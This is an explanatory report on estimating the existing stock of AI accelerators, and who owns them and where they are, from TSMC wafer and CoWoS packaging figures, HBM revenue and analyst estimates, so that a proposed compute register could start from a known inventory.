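# Reconstructing where AI chips went from fabrication, packaging and shipment records

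## Why a starting inventory is needed and how an AI chip reaches a data center

AI chips, or accelerators, are data-center processors built for training or running AI models. The main families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Large models need thousands of these chips working together, and only a few companies can make them, so some proposals for governing AI start with the chips. Under these proposals, a public authority would keep a register of industrial AI chips, with their owners and locations, and could later use it to limit what the chips do or to switch them off.

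Such a register can record every new chip from the day it opens, but chips sold earlier are harder to account for. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. The starting inventory is the list of chips that exist on the day the register opens. Much of it would have to come from records that companies keep for their own purposes, such as wafer orders, memory shipments, invoices and equipment accounts.

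In *d/acc*, a post on defensive technology, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) describes a scheme that has this problem. He would rather restrain dangerous AI through legal liability, but if he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would want the ability to cut worldwide computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. He points to existing proposals for registering hardware and verifying its location as ways to do this. A more advanced version would put a trusted chip into newly produced industrial AI hardware, which would stop running unless it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. A signature would work for all devices or for none, so nobody could exempt a favored user. The scheme would not cover consumer hardware. Buterin regards it as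 a stopgap, since whatever needs a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

The weekly signature only constrains hardware that carries the extra chip. The millions of chips already in service can only be covered by registration and location checks, which both require somebody to know the chips exist. Waiting for the old stock to age out would take years. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity kept growing at that rate, chips sold before opening day would still make up 40 percent of it after one year and 16 percent after two. Their share would take about two and a half years to fall below 10 percent, the amount that a 90 percent cut leaves running, and about five years to fall below one percent. Retirements would shorten the wait and slower growth would lengthen it, but either way it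 would be long for a capability meant for emergencies.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly divide the task into locating the chips at some initial point in time and then continuing to monitor them. For the first step, they suggest self-reporting with physical inspections, or monitoring at the fabrication plants. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers because covert sites may be hard to detect and distributed training can split one training run across many sites. They also argue that the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. However, monitoring chips as they move through the supply chain is easier than reconstructing their movements years later, which depends on who recorded what.

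### From wafer to rack

An Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, begins as a set of design files. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes the steps that follow. Nvidia prepares the design for a specific manufacturing process and sends the files to a fabrication plant, in this case one owned by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). In hundreds of steps, the plant prints many copies of the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. A packaging facility then cuts the wafer into dies, or single pieces of silicon, and tests them. The share that passes is called the yield. Engineers also use the word for the share of finished packages that work.

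The logic die does the arithmetic and needs a very fast supply of data, which comes from stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and ship the stacks to TSMC. TSMC then uses a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to join logic and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. CoWoS is TSMC's form of advanced packaging, and other firms offer equivalents. The H100 has one logic die and six stacks, but most versions ship with only five stacks enabled, so simply dividing memory shipments by stacks per chip can give the wrong chip count.

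After a final round of tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, the finished package counts as one AI chip, however many dies it holds. Vendors do not always count this way. Nvidia's Blackwell package contains two logic dies, and when chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China, he was counting dies. Epoch AI reads the figure as 3 million chips. An inventory that treated each of the 6 million as a separate chip would have doubled the Blackwell count.

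The package then goes onto a circuit board, and the board goes into a server, which might hold eight H100s. Blackwell chips mostly arrive in complete racks of 72. Nvidia sells some servers itself, but Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that Nvidia-built H100 servers brought in only about 20 percent of its data-center revenue. Other companies, including server assemblers such as Dell and Supermicro, assembled or sold the rest. So the first buyer Nvidia records is often a company that will pass the chip on.

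Every company along this route records what it makes, buys and bills for, but most of that information never becomes public. The table lists what the records should contain, given the work each company does.

| Stage | Who holds the record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Chip designer, or a partner that orders on its behalf | Wafers ordered for each design | How many working chips came out |
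| Wafer | TSMC or another foundry | Wafers processed for each customer | Losses in packaging; final buyers |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM stacks shipped | Which chips the stacks went into |
| Packaging | TSMC or another packaging firm | Finished packages of each design | Everything after they leave the plant |
| Sale | Chip designer | Chips sold, by model and first buyer | The final owner, if the buyer is an assembler |
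| Server | Server assembler | Machines sold, buyer, delivery address | Resale and relocation |
| Ownership | Cloud company or other purchaser | Equipment on its accounts | Chips that it rents from someone else |
| Rack | Data-center operator | Machines installed in a building | Chips in storage or at other sites |

In-house chips, which a cloud or internet company designs mainly for its own data centers, take a shorter path. Google sets the architecture of its TPUs, while the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. Google then buys the chips from Broadcom. Because there is no open-market sale, the useful records are those of Broadcom and Google.

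### Few makers, many holders

Very few companies appear in the upper half of the table. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them, and it depends on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. New entrants would have to master fabrication at close to the scale of individual atoms. Design is also a barrier. Grunewald and Phenicie note that companies with tens of thousands of employees take a year or longer to design a leading AI chip.

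A factory's records are more useful for tracking AI chips when most of its output goes into them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates the share of each input that went to the four leading US designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. They take roughly 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, and they used nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. They used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, PCs and networking equipment also need those wafers. Totals for CoWoS packaging and HBM therefore mostly reflect AI chips, while wafer totals have to be broken down by customer and design before they are of much use.

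China has a partly separate supply chain. Huawei's Ascend chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and US export controls have recently pushed their production away from TSMC. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that Huawei relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported HBM until the controls tightened. Some of the Ascend stock has therefore left traces in the records of the same few suppliers.

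After packaging, AI chips go to many different buyers. The largest are the hyperscalers (Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle), but chips also go to smaller cloud companies, AI developers, governments and resellers. The firms best placed to know how many chips exist generally don't know where they ended up.

### The H100-equivalent and the world stock

A plain count of chips mixes very unequal machines. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units shipped by late 2025 but over 66 percent of the computing capacity, which means that its average chip had roughly twice the capacity of everybody else's. Analysts get round this by converting each chip into H100-equivalents. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, is:

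H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

The operations counted are "dense" ones, which excludes the higher speeds that vendors quote for calculations that skip zeros. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many dense operations as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is weaker than an H100. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips match one H100, so one million equal about 670,000 H100-equivalents.

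The ratio comes from paper specifications, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. An authority that cared mostly about AI agents might therefore want a different unit. The H100-equivalent is still the common unit for adding up a stock of different chips, and most published estimates of supply, ownership and location can be compared in it.

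Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) gives a world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at March 31, 2026. The 20 million mentioned earlier is the number of chips, and it stops in late 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* had put cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The March total is already out of date. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring it past 30 million by the end of September 2026. This is an extrapolation, but Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter alone came to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

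Epoch AI's total is uncertain because chip companies rarely publish unit sales. Epoch AI works mostly from revenue, prices and analysts' reports, and most of its 90 percent intervals span about a factor of two. It does not subtract retired chips, which pushes the total above the working stock. It also leaves out smaller designers and starts its records in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, which pushes the total down. Sales have grown so fast that the missing early years probably matter little for capacity, but they matter more for a register meant to list every device, since unrecorded old chips still run. Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are delivered and ready to install, so the total will include some that are in warehouses waiting for power or a building.

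### How many, whose and where

Tracing AI chips means finding out how many exist, who owns them, and where they are. Count coverage is the share of all AI computing capacity whose existence is known, owner coverage is the share whose owner is known, and site coverage is the share whose physical location is known.

More is known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so owner coverage is already fairly high at the level of company names. Cottier could place 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26 percent, in data centers that Epoch AI had studied. Epoch AI had extended its search by September 2026, and its *AI data centers* reports coverage of an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites. Both site figures use Epoch AI's own world total as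 the denominator, so any error in that total affects both. Customs records cover more of the capacity but locate it only by country, which is of little help to an inspector looking for the chips. They show that 72 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting China's own production.

Sometimes a site is known but the owner of its chips is not. Epoch AI lists a campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia, run by the data-center company DayOne, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026, but names neither an owner nor a user for the chips. The owner and the user can also be different companies. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data center in Indiana, and Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most frontier developers do not own the chips they work with, so a list of AI laboratories would be a poor substitute for a list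 of owners.

Count coverage is hard to calculate because nobody can directly observe the chips missing from the count. An investigator can get around this by comparing one record with another. If the four US designers take 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS output, the investigator has to match the other 15 to 20 percent to other customers and products. The residual is the part of the known supply that cannot be assigned to any known product or owner. It may consist of test runs, scrap, unsold stock or the products of a small designer that no database tracks. It may also include chips that somebody wants to keep off a register, and an investigator cannot tell these possibilities apart by subtraction alone.

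## Counting chips from logic wafers and advanced packaging

TSMC does not publish how many AI chips it makes or how many wafers it processes for each customer, but every quarter it reports how its wafer revenue divides among its manufacturing processes, called nodes and labeled in nanometers. The leading AI chips are made on the 5 nm and 3 nm families. (Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell use a variant of 5 nm that TSMC markets as "4 nm".) An outsider can estimate roughly how many wafers TSMC processed at each node by dividing the node's revenue by the price of a wafer.

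### From revenue to wafers

Epoch AI estimated TSMC's wafer output for each quarter of 2024 and 2025 by dividing revenue by the price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at Epoch AI's central price estimate of $20,000. It earned $10.08 billion from the 5 nm family, or 576,000 wafers at $17,500 each. To estimate the worldwide total, Epoch AI divided TSMC's wafer count by TSMC's share of advanced capacity, which it assumes is 90 percent, give or take five points.

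TSMC reports the revenue, but the price is an estimate. Epoch AI allows a range of $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer, so the estimate of 400,000 wafers could be as low as 364,000 or as high as 471,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm shipments are lower in every quarter of 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | 3 nm revenue | Wafers, Epoch AI | Wafers, SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
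| First | $4.87 billion | 244,000 | 215,000 |
| Second | $6.03 billion | 302,000 | 285,000 |
| Third | $6.64 billion | 332,000 | 300,000 |
| Fourth | $8.01 billion | 400,000 | 385,000 |

Epoch AI suspects that its fixed price of $20,000 per wafer is inaccurate, because real prices depend on the customer, the volume and the version of the process. If the true average was higher, the method counted too many wafers. A single price per node may become even less accurate in future. *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites an investment adviser who expects TSMC to charge about 10 percent more in 2027 for AI and other high-performance products, but only about 5 percent more for consumer products.

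The same calculation works for newer quarters. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC had sales of $46.72 billion and attributed 33 percent to 3 nm, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 770,000 3 nm wafers. The true number is probably lower, because TSMC's percentages apply only to wafer revenue, which excludes packaging and other services, and because wafer prices rose during the year. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* reports that TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers in total that quarter. That count doesn't depend on an assumed price, but it combines the newest processes with much older ones.

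### Why logic wafers constrain the count weakly

Turning wafers into chips takes a second calculation. Epoch AI's formula, with the number of dies per chip written out separately, is:

Logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The formula for logic wafers includes packaging yield because a failed package usually ruins a good die. Epoch AI estimates die yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85 percent, with large dies, such as those in AI chips, at the lower end. If 62 dies fit on a wafer, each chip needs two and 95 percent of packages work, 100,000 wafers make 1.47 million chips at a die yield of 50 percent and 2.50 million at 85 percent. TSMC and its customers know the yield of each design, but outsiders have to guess.

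The bigger difficulty is that few of these wafers go into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of these chips used about 10 percent of advanced logic capacity in 2025, up from about 7 percent in 2024. Apple alone probably took more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. Epoch AI's central price estimates imply that TSMC shipped about 3.4 million 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2025, of which roughly 350,000 were for AI chips. If the real prices of both nodes were at the edges of Epoch AI's ranges, the total could be anywhere from 3.2 million to 3.9 million, a spread twice as large as the AI share. An investigator who subtracted the wafers used for phone, PC and networking chips from the total could therefore miss every AI chip made that year, or count twice as many as existed, even with correct arithmetic.

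Estimates based on revenue by node may improve a little with Nvidia's Rubin generation, which moves to 3 nm. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) describes 3 nm capacity as scarce and fiercely contested. As AI chips take up more of the node, errors about other products will matter less. For existing AI chips, however, revenue by node sets only a loose ceiling on the count.

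### Packaging as a count

Packaging does better because AI chips take most of it. In 2025 the four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. (The 80 to 85 percent given earlier describes the later part of the year. In the first quarter, before TSMC's expansion eased the shortage, the share was 99 percent.) The formula is also shorter:

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

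A CoWoS wafer is the disc on which TSMC mounts logic dies and memory before cutting it into packages. Since one package is one AI chip, the formula needs neither the die yield nor the number of dies per chip. Turned round, it gives chips from wafers:

Chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

At 15 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, 100,000 wafers produce 1.425 million chips. With 14 packages per wafer the count is 1.33 million, and with 16 it is 1.52 million, so an error of one package per wafer changes the count by 95,000 chips, or nearly 7 percent. Yield matters less. Epoch AI uses 95 to 99 percent for CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, which serves Hopper, TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips. Raising the yield from 95 to 99 percent adds only 60,000 chips to the example. CoWoS-L, the version TSMC introduced for Blackwell, had lower yields until a design change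 largely fixed the problem in late 2024.

Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by laying out the dies and memory stacks side by side, estimating the size of the base they need, and calculating how many bases fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. The number differs from chip to chip and is falling as packages grow, so a wafer total is of little use without knowing which chips were on the wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages 5.5 times the size of a standard lithography field, which measures 858 square millimeters, and claims yields above 98 percent for them. By area alone, fewer than 15 of these fit on a wafer. TSMC plans packages 14 times the standard field for 2028, and fewer than six of those would fit.

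Epoch AI estimated chip sales first, mostly from revenue, and then used the formula to work out how many CoWoS wafers those chips must have needed. Its wafer figures for Nvidia or Google can't independently confirm its chip counts, because they were calculated from those counts. An independent check needs a wafer figure from somebody who looked at the packaging plants.

### Capacity, output and the residual

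TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity either. Epoch AI takes year-end estimates from trade publications and analysts.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

It then interpolates linearly between the year-end figures and adds up the monthly values, which gives roughly 645,000 wafers for 2025. The four designers account for 87 percent of these, leaving about 84,000. At the example's 15 packages per wafer and 95 percent yield, those wafers would make 1.2 million AI chips.

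It is unlikely that so many chips went uncounted. Epoch AI interprets the CoWoS residual as a mixture of demand from designers it does not track, which its FAQ says include Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, and production lines that were partly idle while TSMC was expanding. The residual also includes errors in the estimates for the four big designers. In 10,000 simulations of 2025 that randomly varied the uncertain inputs, the four designers' use almost never exceeded supply. Epoch AI concludes that the gap is probably real, though its makeup is uncertain. It is much less confident in its estimates for single quarters, particularly the first quarter of 2025, when estimated use and supply were almost equal.

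The simulations still assume that capacity grew smoothly, and nobody outside TSMC knows whether it did. If capacity had stayed flat until the end of June 2025 and then climbed to the same year-end level, the year's total would have been about 548,000 wafers. That is slightly less than the roughly 560,000 that the four designers supposedly used, so the residual would have disappeared. There is no evidence that this happened, but the timing of the expansion affects the residual as much as a fairly large undeclared customer would.

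Capacity also differs from output. A monthly capacity figure describes what the lines could process if they ran full, with the right product and nothing else missing. Customers sometimes give back capacity they have booked. Saleem, in *Morgan Stanley*, reports the bank's finding that AMD and Broadcom released CoWoS-S capacity because of weak demand, which let Nvidia convert it to CoWoS-L. Other steps, such as testing, can also limit output. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin might take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. The difference between capacity and output shrinks in a shortage, because TSMC has a strong incentive to keep its lines busy. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported that TSMC's chief executive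 called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026. Capacity is thus a better guide to output in late 2024 or 2026 than in mid-2025, when stocks of CoWoS-S were building up.

### Lags

A chip uses wafer and packaging capacity weeks before it is sold, so comparing a quarter's sales with the same quarter's capacity gives the wrong share. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about 10 weeks before the sale (range 8 to 14) and that the chip enters the packaging line about 8 weeks before (range 6 to 10). It uses these lags to divide each quarter's sales in fixed proportions between that quarter's capacity and the previous quarter's. If 300,000 chips were sold in the second quarter, it would assign 200,000 to the first quarter's packaging capacity and 100,000 to the second quarter's. For logic wafers, the split would be about 231,000 and 69,000.

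Epoch AI uses different starting points for logic and packaging because the supply figures measure different things. TSMC's revenue comes from finished wafers, so Epoch AI dates logic to the day the wafer is finished. Packaging capacity limits how much can be on the line at once, so Epoch AI dates packaging to the time the chip spends on the line.

These durations come from general industry sources, and Epoch AI's publications give different figures. An earlier Epoch AI analysis used 16 weeks for logic, and its FAQ gives 12. That analysis also used a smaller figure for packaging supply, 580,000 to 625,000 wafers, and found that the four designers took over 90 percent of CoWoS and about 12 percent of advanced logic. The small change in the CoWoS share, from over 90 percent to 87 percent, raises the residual from less than 10 percent to 13 percent.

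The lag also means that many chips would be inside packaging plants or on their way to a buyer on the day a register opens. A plant that takes in 100,000 wafers a month receives about 184,000 in eight weeks. Using the example's figures, that is 2.6 million chips that have used packaging capacity but no customer has paid for. Whoever draws up the starting inventory has to decide whether to include these chips or count them as new production, and apply the same rule at every plant.

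### How well the analysts agree

Epoch AI's central estimate for Nvidia in 2025 is 377,000 CoWoS wafers, about 59 percent of supply. Epoch AI describes this estimate as in line with other published ones, and it compares several of its other figures directly with JP Morgan's.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI, wafers | JP Morgan, wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
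| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (all of Broadcom) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (all of Broadcom) |

JP Morgan's and Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia and AMD are within 10 percent of each other. Their estimates for Google may differ because JP Morgan included chips for other customers of Broadcom, such as Meta, along with the TPUs that Broadcom orders from TSMC for Google. Another firm, Global Semi Research, estimates about 80,000 wafers for Google in 2025, almost exactly Epoch AI's number.

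This agreement is fairly good, but it is hard to say how much it proves. JP Morgan does not publish its method. The trade site SemiWiki supplied some of the capacity figures behind Epoch AI's totals and some of the market shares Epoch AI uses to check its results. If several analysts talk to the same contacts at the same suppliers, they will agree even if those contacts are wrong.

The estimates for 2026 are further apart. Morgan Stanley puts world CoWoS demand at 689,000 wafers in 2025 and 1.394 million in 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026). The 2025 figure is 7 percent above Epoch AI's supply estimate. The 2026 figure is 37 percent above the roughly 1.02 million wafers implied by the midpoints of Epoch AI's capacity series, partly because Epoch AI's last entry is out of date. Morgan Stanley has since raised its 2026 capacity forecast from 100,000 wafers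 a month to between 120,000 and 130,000, according to Tiger Brokers' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. By September 2026 it was using 130,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *大摩：2028年AI半導體支出增幅將高於CSP資本支出增幅 看好二台廠*. Tom's Hardware cites industry estimates of a little over 106,000.

Forecasts for 2027 have risen even faster. In March 2026, the broker KGI raised its estimate for the end of 2027 from 155,000 to 170,000 wafers a month (*Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion*, 2026). By October, the industry estimates in Tom's Hardware included a target of 227,000. A register would not depend on forecasts, but the same analysts also supply the figures for past years, and those differ too. For 2023, Morgan Stanley gives 23,000 wafers a month, while Epoch AI gives at most 16,000.

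### Who gets the capacity in 2026

Morgan Stanley has also estimated how TSMC divides its CoWoS capacity among customers in 2026. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's *台積電成最大贏家！AI封裝重構半導體格局、大摩點名CoWoS、CPO、WoW三大技術* reports the estimate as 875,000 wafers, or about 60 percent, for Nvidia, about 20 percent for Broadcom and about 8 percent for AMD. Multiplying the bank's total of 1.394 million wafers by these percentages gives roughly 280,000 for Broadcom and 110,000 for AMD.

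In July 2026 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to ship 5.4 million Blackwell and about 2 million Rubin chips that year, according to 聯合新聞網's *外資驚爆輝達、超微2027戰略地圖定錨！ 這些台廠躍升大贏家*. That is about 8.5 chips for each of Nvidia's 875,000 wafers. Putting those wafers straight into the formula, at 15 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, would give about 12.5 million chips, roughly 5 million more than the forecast.

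Some of the missing packages are probably not AI chips. Nvidia's Vera, a general-purpose server processor (CPU), also uses a form of CoWoS. Morgan Stanley expects Vera shipments to double to 5.75 million in 2027, which implies about 2.9 million in 2026. If Nvidia's 875,000 wafers include these CPUs, the average rises to nearly 12 packages per wafer. Rubin's package may also be too large for 15 to fit on a wafer, and the lag pushes chips from the last weeks of 2026 into 2027 shipments. Together, these factors could close the gap, but an investigator couldn't tell whether they did without TSMC's data.

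The Vera example also shows that a designer's share of CoWoS can stay high while a smaller fraction of it goes to AI chips. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's Venice server CPUs to reduce the CoWoS capacity available for AI GPUs in 2027. The 87 percent share in 2025 was almost entirely AI chips, but a similar share in 2027 would include millions of CPUs.

### Chips that bypass CoWoS

Companies other than TSMC also do advanced packaging, and their share is growing. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) predicts shipments of 26 million high-end cloud AI chips in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them. The other 14.2 percent, about 3.7 million chips, would not appear in TSMC's packaging records.

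The main alternatives to TSMC for advanced packaging are Intel and two specialist packaging companies, ASE (including its subsidiary SPIL) and Amkor. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor to need 466,000 wafers in 2027 for processes similar to CoWoS, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. Most of this growth comes from the Venice and Vera CPUs, which TSMC lacks the capacity to package, so adding ASE's and Amkor's wafers to TSMC's would bring in more CPUs than AI chips. The 2026 figure works out to about 85,000 wafers, so leaving these two companies out still makes little difference to an estimate of the existing stock.

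Intel's share consists of AI chips. Some of Amazon's Trainium 3 should use Intel's process, called EMIB, in the first half of 2027, and Google's TPU v9 should follow in the first half of 2028. EMIB uses small silicon bridges set into the board beneath the dies instead of a large silicon base under the whole package, so there is no CoWoS wafer to count. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that Taiwanese analysts have converted Intel's capacity into an equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, but for a register it would be simpler to ask Intel how many packages it finished.

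Some AI chips need no advanced packaging. Nvidia's L40S, a data-center GPU, uses ordinary graphics memory on the circuit board. Groq's first inference chip keeps its working memory on the logic die, and Cerebras makes a whole wafer into one processor, so CoWoS figures don't include any of the three. TSMC makes the L40S and the newer Cerebras processors on 5 nm-class wafers, but the public figures combine them with phone and PC chips.

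### What the companies' own records would add

Everything above is an outsider's estimate of counts TSMC already has. A chip plant moves wafers in lots, usually of 25, and logs each lot's customer, design and processing steps. It also records the test results for the dies on each wafer. The packaging plant logs which dies went in and how many finished packages came out. An auditor with these records could look up the number of good packages for each design without needing the wafer price, yields, packages per wafer or lag. Scrap and test runs would be recorded separately, so the CoWoS residual would shrink to whatever the auditor still could not explain.

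The logic records would then be more useful than the packaging records, although the public figures suggest the opposite. Logic wafer counts are a weak constraint on estimates of AI chip production only because outsiders cannot tell an AI wafer from a phone wafer. TSMC can tell them apart by their chip designs, and its wafer lot records would include the L40S as well as the Trainium dies that go to Intel for packaging. An auditor could compare the number of good dies that leave TSMC with the number that ASE, Amkor or Intel received, and ask about any difference.

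For now, most of the packaging records should be in one place, because as of September 2026 TSMC did all its advanced packaging in Taiwan, including for wafers flown in from its Arizona plant. That will change as TSMC builds packaging lines in Arizona. It may also hand more of the last step, mounting the assembly on its substrate, to partners such as Amkor, according to a Morgan Stanley survey in 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026). The partner would then hold the final count of working packages.

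Lot records identify the company that placed the order. Broadcom places the order for TPUs, and an intermediary ordered the TSMC dies that ended up in Huawei's chips.

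## Counting chips from high-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides a second way to count AI chips, because its three main makers sell almost all of it for these chips and the amount in each chip is public. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB, the H200 141 GB, the B200 192 GB and the B300 288 GB. Dividing the total gigabytes used in each model by the gigabytes per chip would give the number of chips without any data on logic wafers. The memory makers don't publish their shipments in that detail, so outsiders have to start from revenue, as they do with TSMC.

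### From one supplier to the world market

Epoch AI estimates the size of the HBM market in each quarter from the revenue of a single supplier:

World HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue ÷ supplier's market share

For example, Micron reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives Micron 21 percent of the HBM market in the third quarter of that year. Dividing $2 billion by 0.21 gives total HBM revenue of about $9.5 billion, which matches Epoch AI's figure for the quarter. Estimating SK Hynix's HBM revenue takes an extra step because the company reports it only as a share of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of working memory that includes HBM. That share was about 30 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth.

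| Quarter | World HBM market, 2024 | World HBM market, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Second | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Third | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Fourth | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |

The quarterly figures add up to about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Micron has given the same two totals, and Goldman Sachs put 2025 at $36 billion. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter, because the quarterly figures depend heavily on Counterpoint Research's market shares. If Micron's share had been 20 percent instead of 21, the market in the example would have been $10 billion. Shares also change quickly. By Counterpoint's figures, SK Hynix fell from 64 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 50 percent a year later, while Samsung rose from 15 to 33 percent. The three companies' shares add up to 100 percent,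 so the method leaves out any HBM made in China.

Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers used about 66 percent of this market in 2024 and 90 percent in 2025, with their share reaching 97 percent by the fourth quarter of 2025. TrendForce's 2025 estimates, which Epoch AI cites as a check, add up to 95 percent for the same four companies.

As with packaging, these estimates can't independently confirm Epoch AI's chip counts, but the size of the market limits how high the counts can be. The four designers used about $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025, and making 12 percent more chips of the same kinds would have taken more memory than the whole market supplied. Memory is a tighter limit than packaging on how many chips the count could have missed. In Epoch AI's simulations of 2025, the designers' use exceeded supply about 5 percent of the time for HBM and almost never for packaging.

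### From dollars to B300s

Turning revenue into chips requires a price:

Chips = HBM revenue × packaging yield ÷ (gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte)

In a cost estimate for Nvidia's B200, Epoch AI prices HBM3E, the memory generation used in the B200 and B300, at $14 to $17 per gigabyte, most likely $15. At $15, $1 billion buys 66.7 million gigabytes. Each B300 uses 288 gigabytes, so this is enough memory for about 231,000 of them. A failed package ruins its memory as well as its logic dies, so at a packaging yield of 95 percent, about 220,000 would work.

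Other reports give much lower prices. *漲逾150%！韓媒：三星HBM4對輝達供應價格看齊SK海力士* (陳, 2025) reports that in November 2025 SK Hynix was charging around $350 for a 12-layer HBM3E stack and Samsung about $200. A B300 has eight of these stacks, each holding 36 GB, so the prices work out to about $9.70 and $5.60 per gigabyte. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) gives about $1.50 per gigabit for Samsung's HBM3E in October 2026, or about $12 per gigabyte.

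| Price used | Per gigabyte | B300s from $1 billion of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, high | $17 | 194,000 |
| Epoch AI, central | $15 | 220,000 |
| Epoch AI, low | $14 | 236,000 |
| Samsung, October 2026 | $12 | 275,000 |
| SK Hynix, November 2025 | $9.70 | 339,000 |
| Samsung, November 2025 | $5.60 | 594,000 |

The count varies by about 20 percent within Epoch AI's range, but by a factor of three across all the published prices. The lowest price is probably unrepresentative, because Samsung had sold some of its HBM3E cheaply to other customers while it waited for Nvidia to approve the product, and it had only 15 to 23 percent of the market in 2025. SK Hynix's price is harder to dismiss because the company was the largest supplier.

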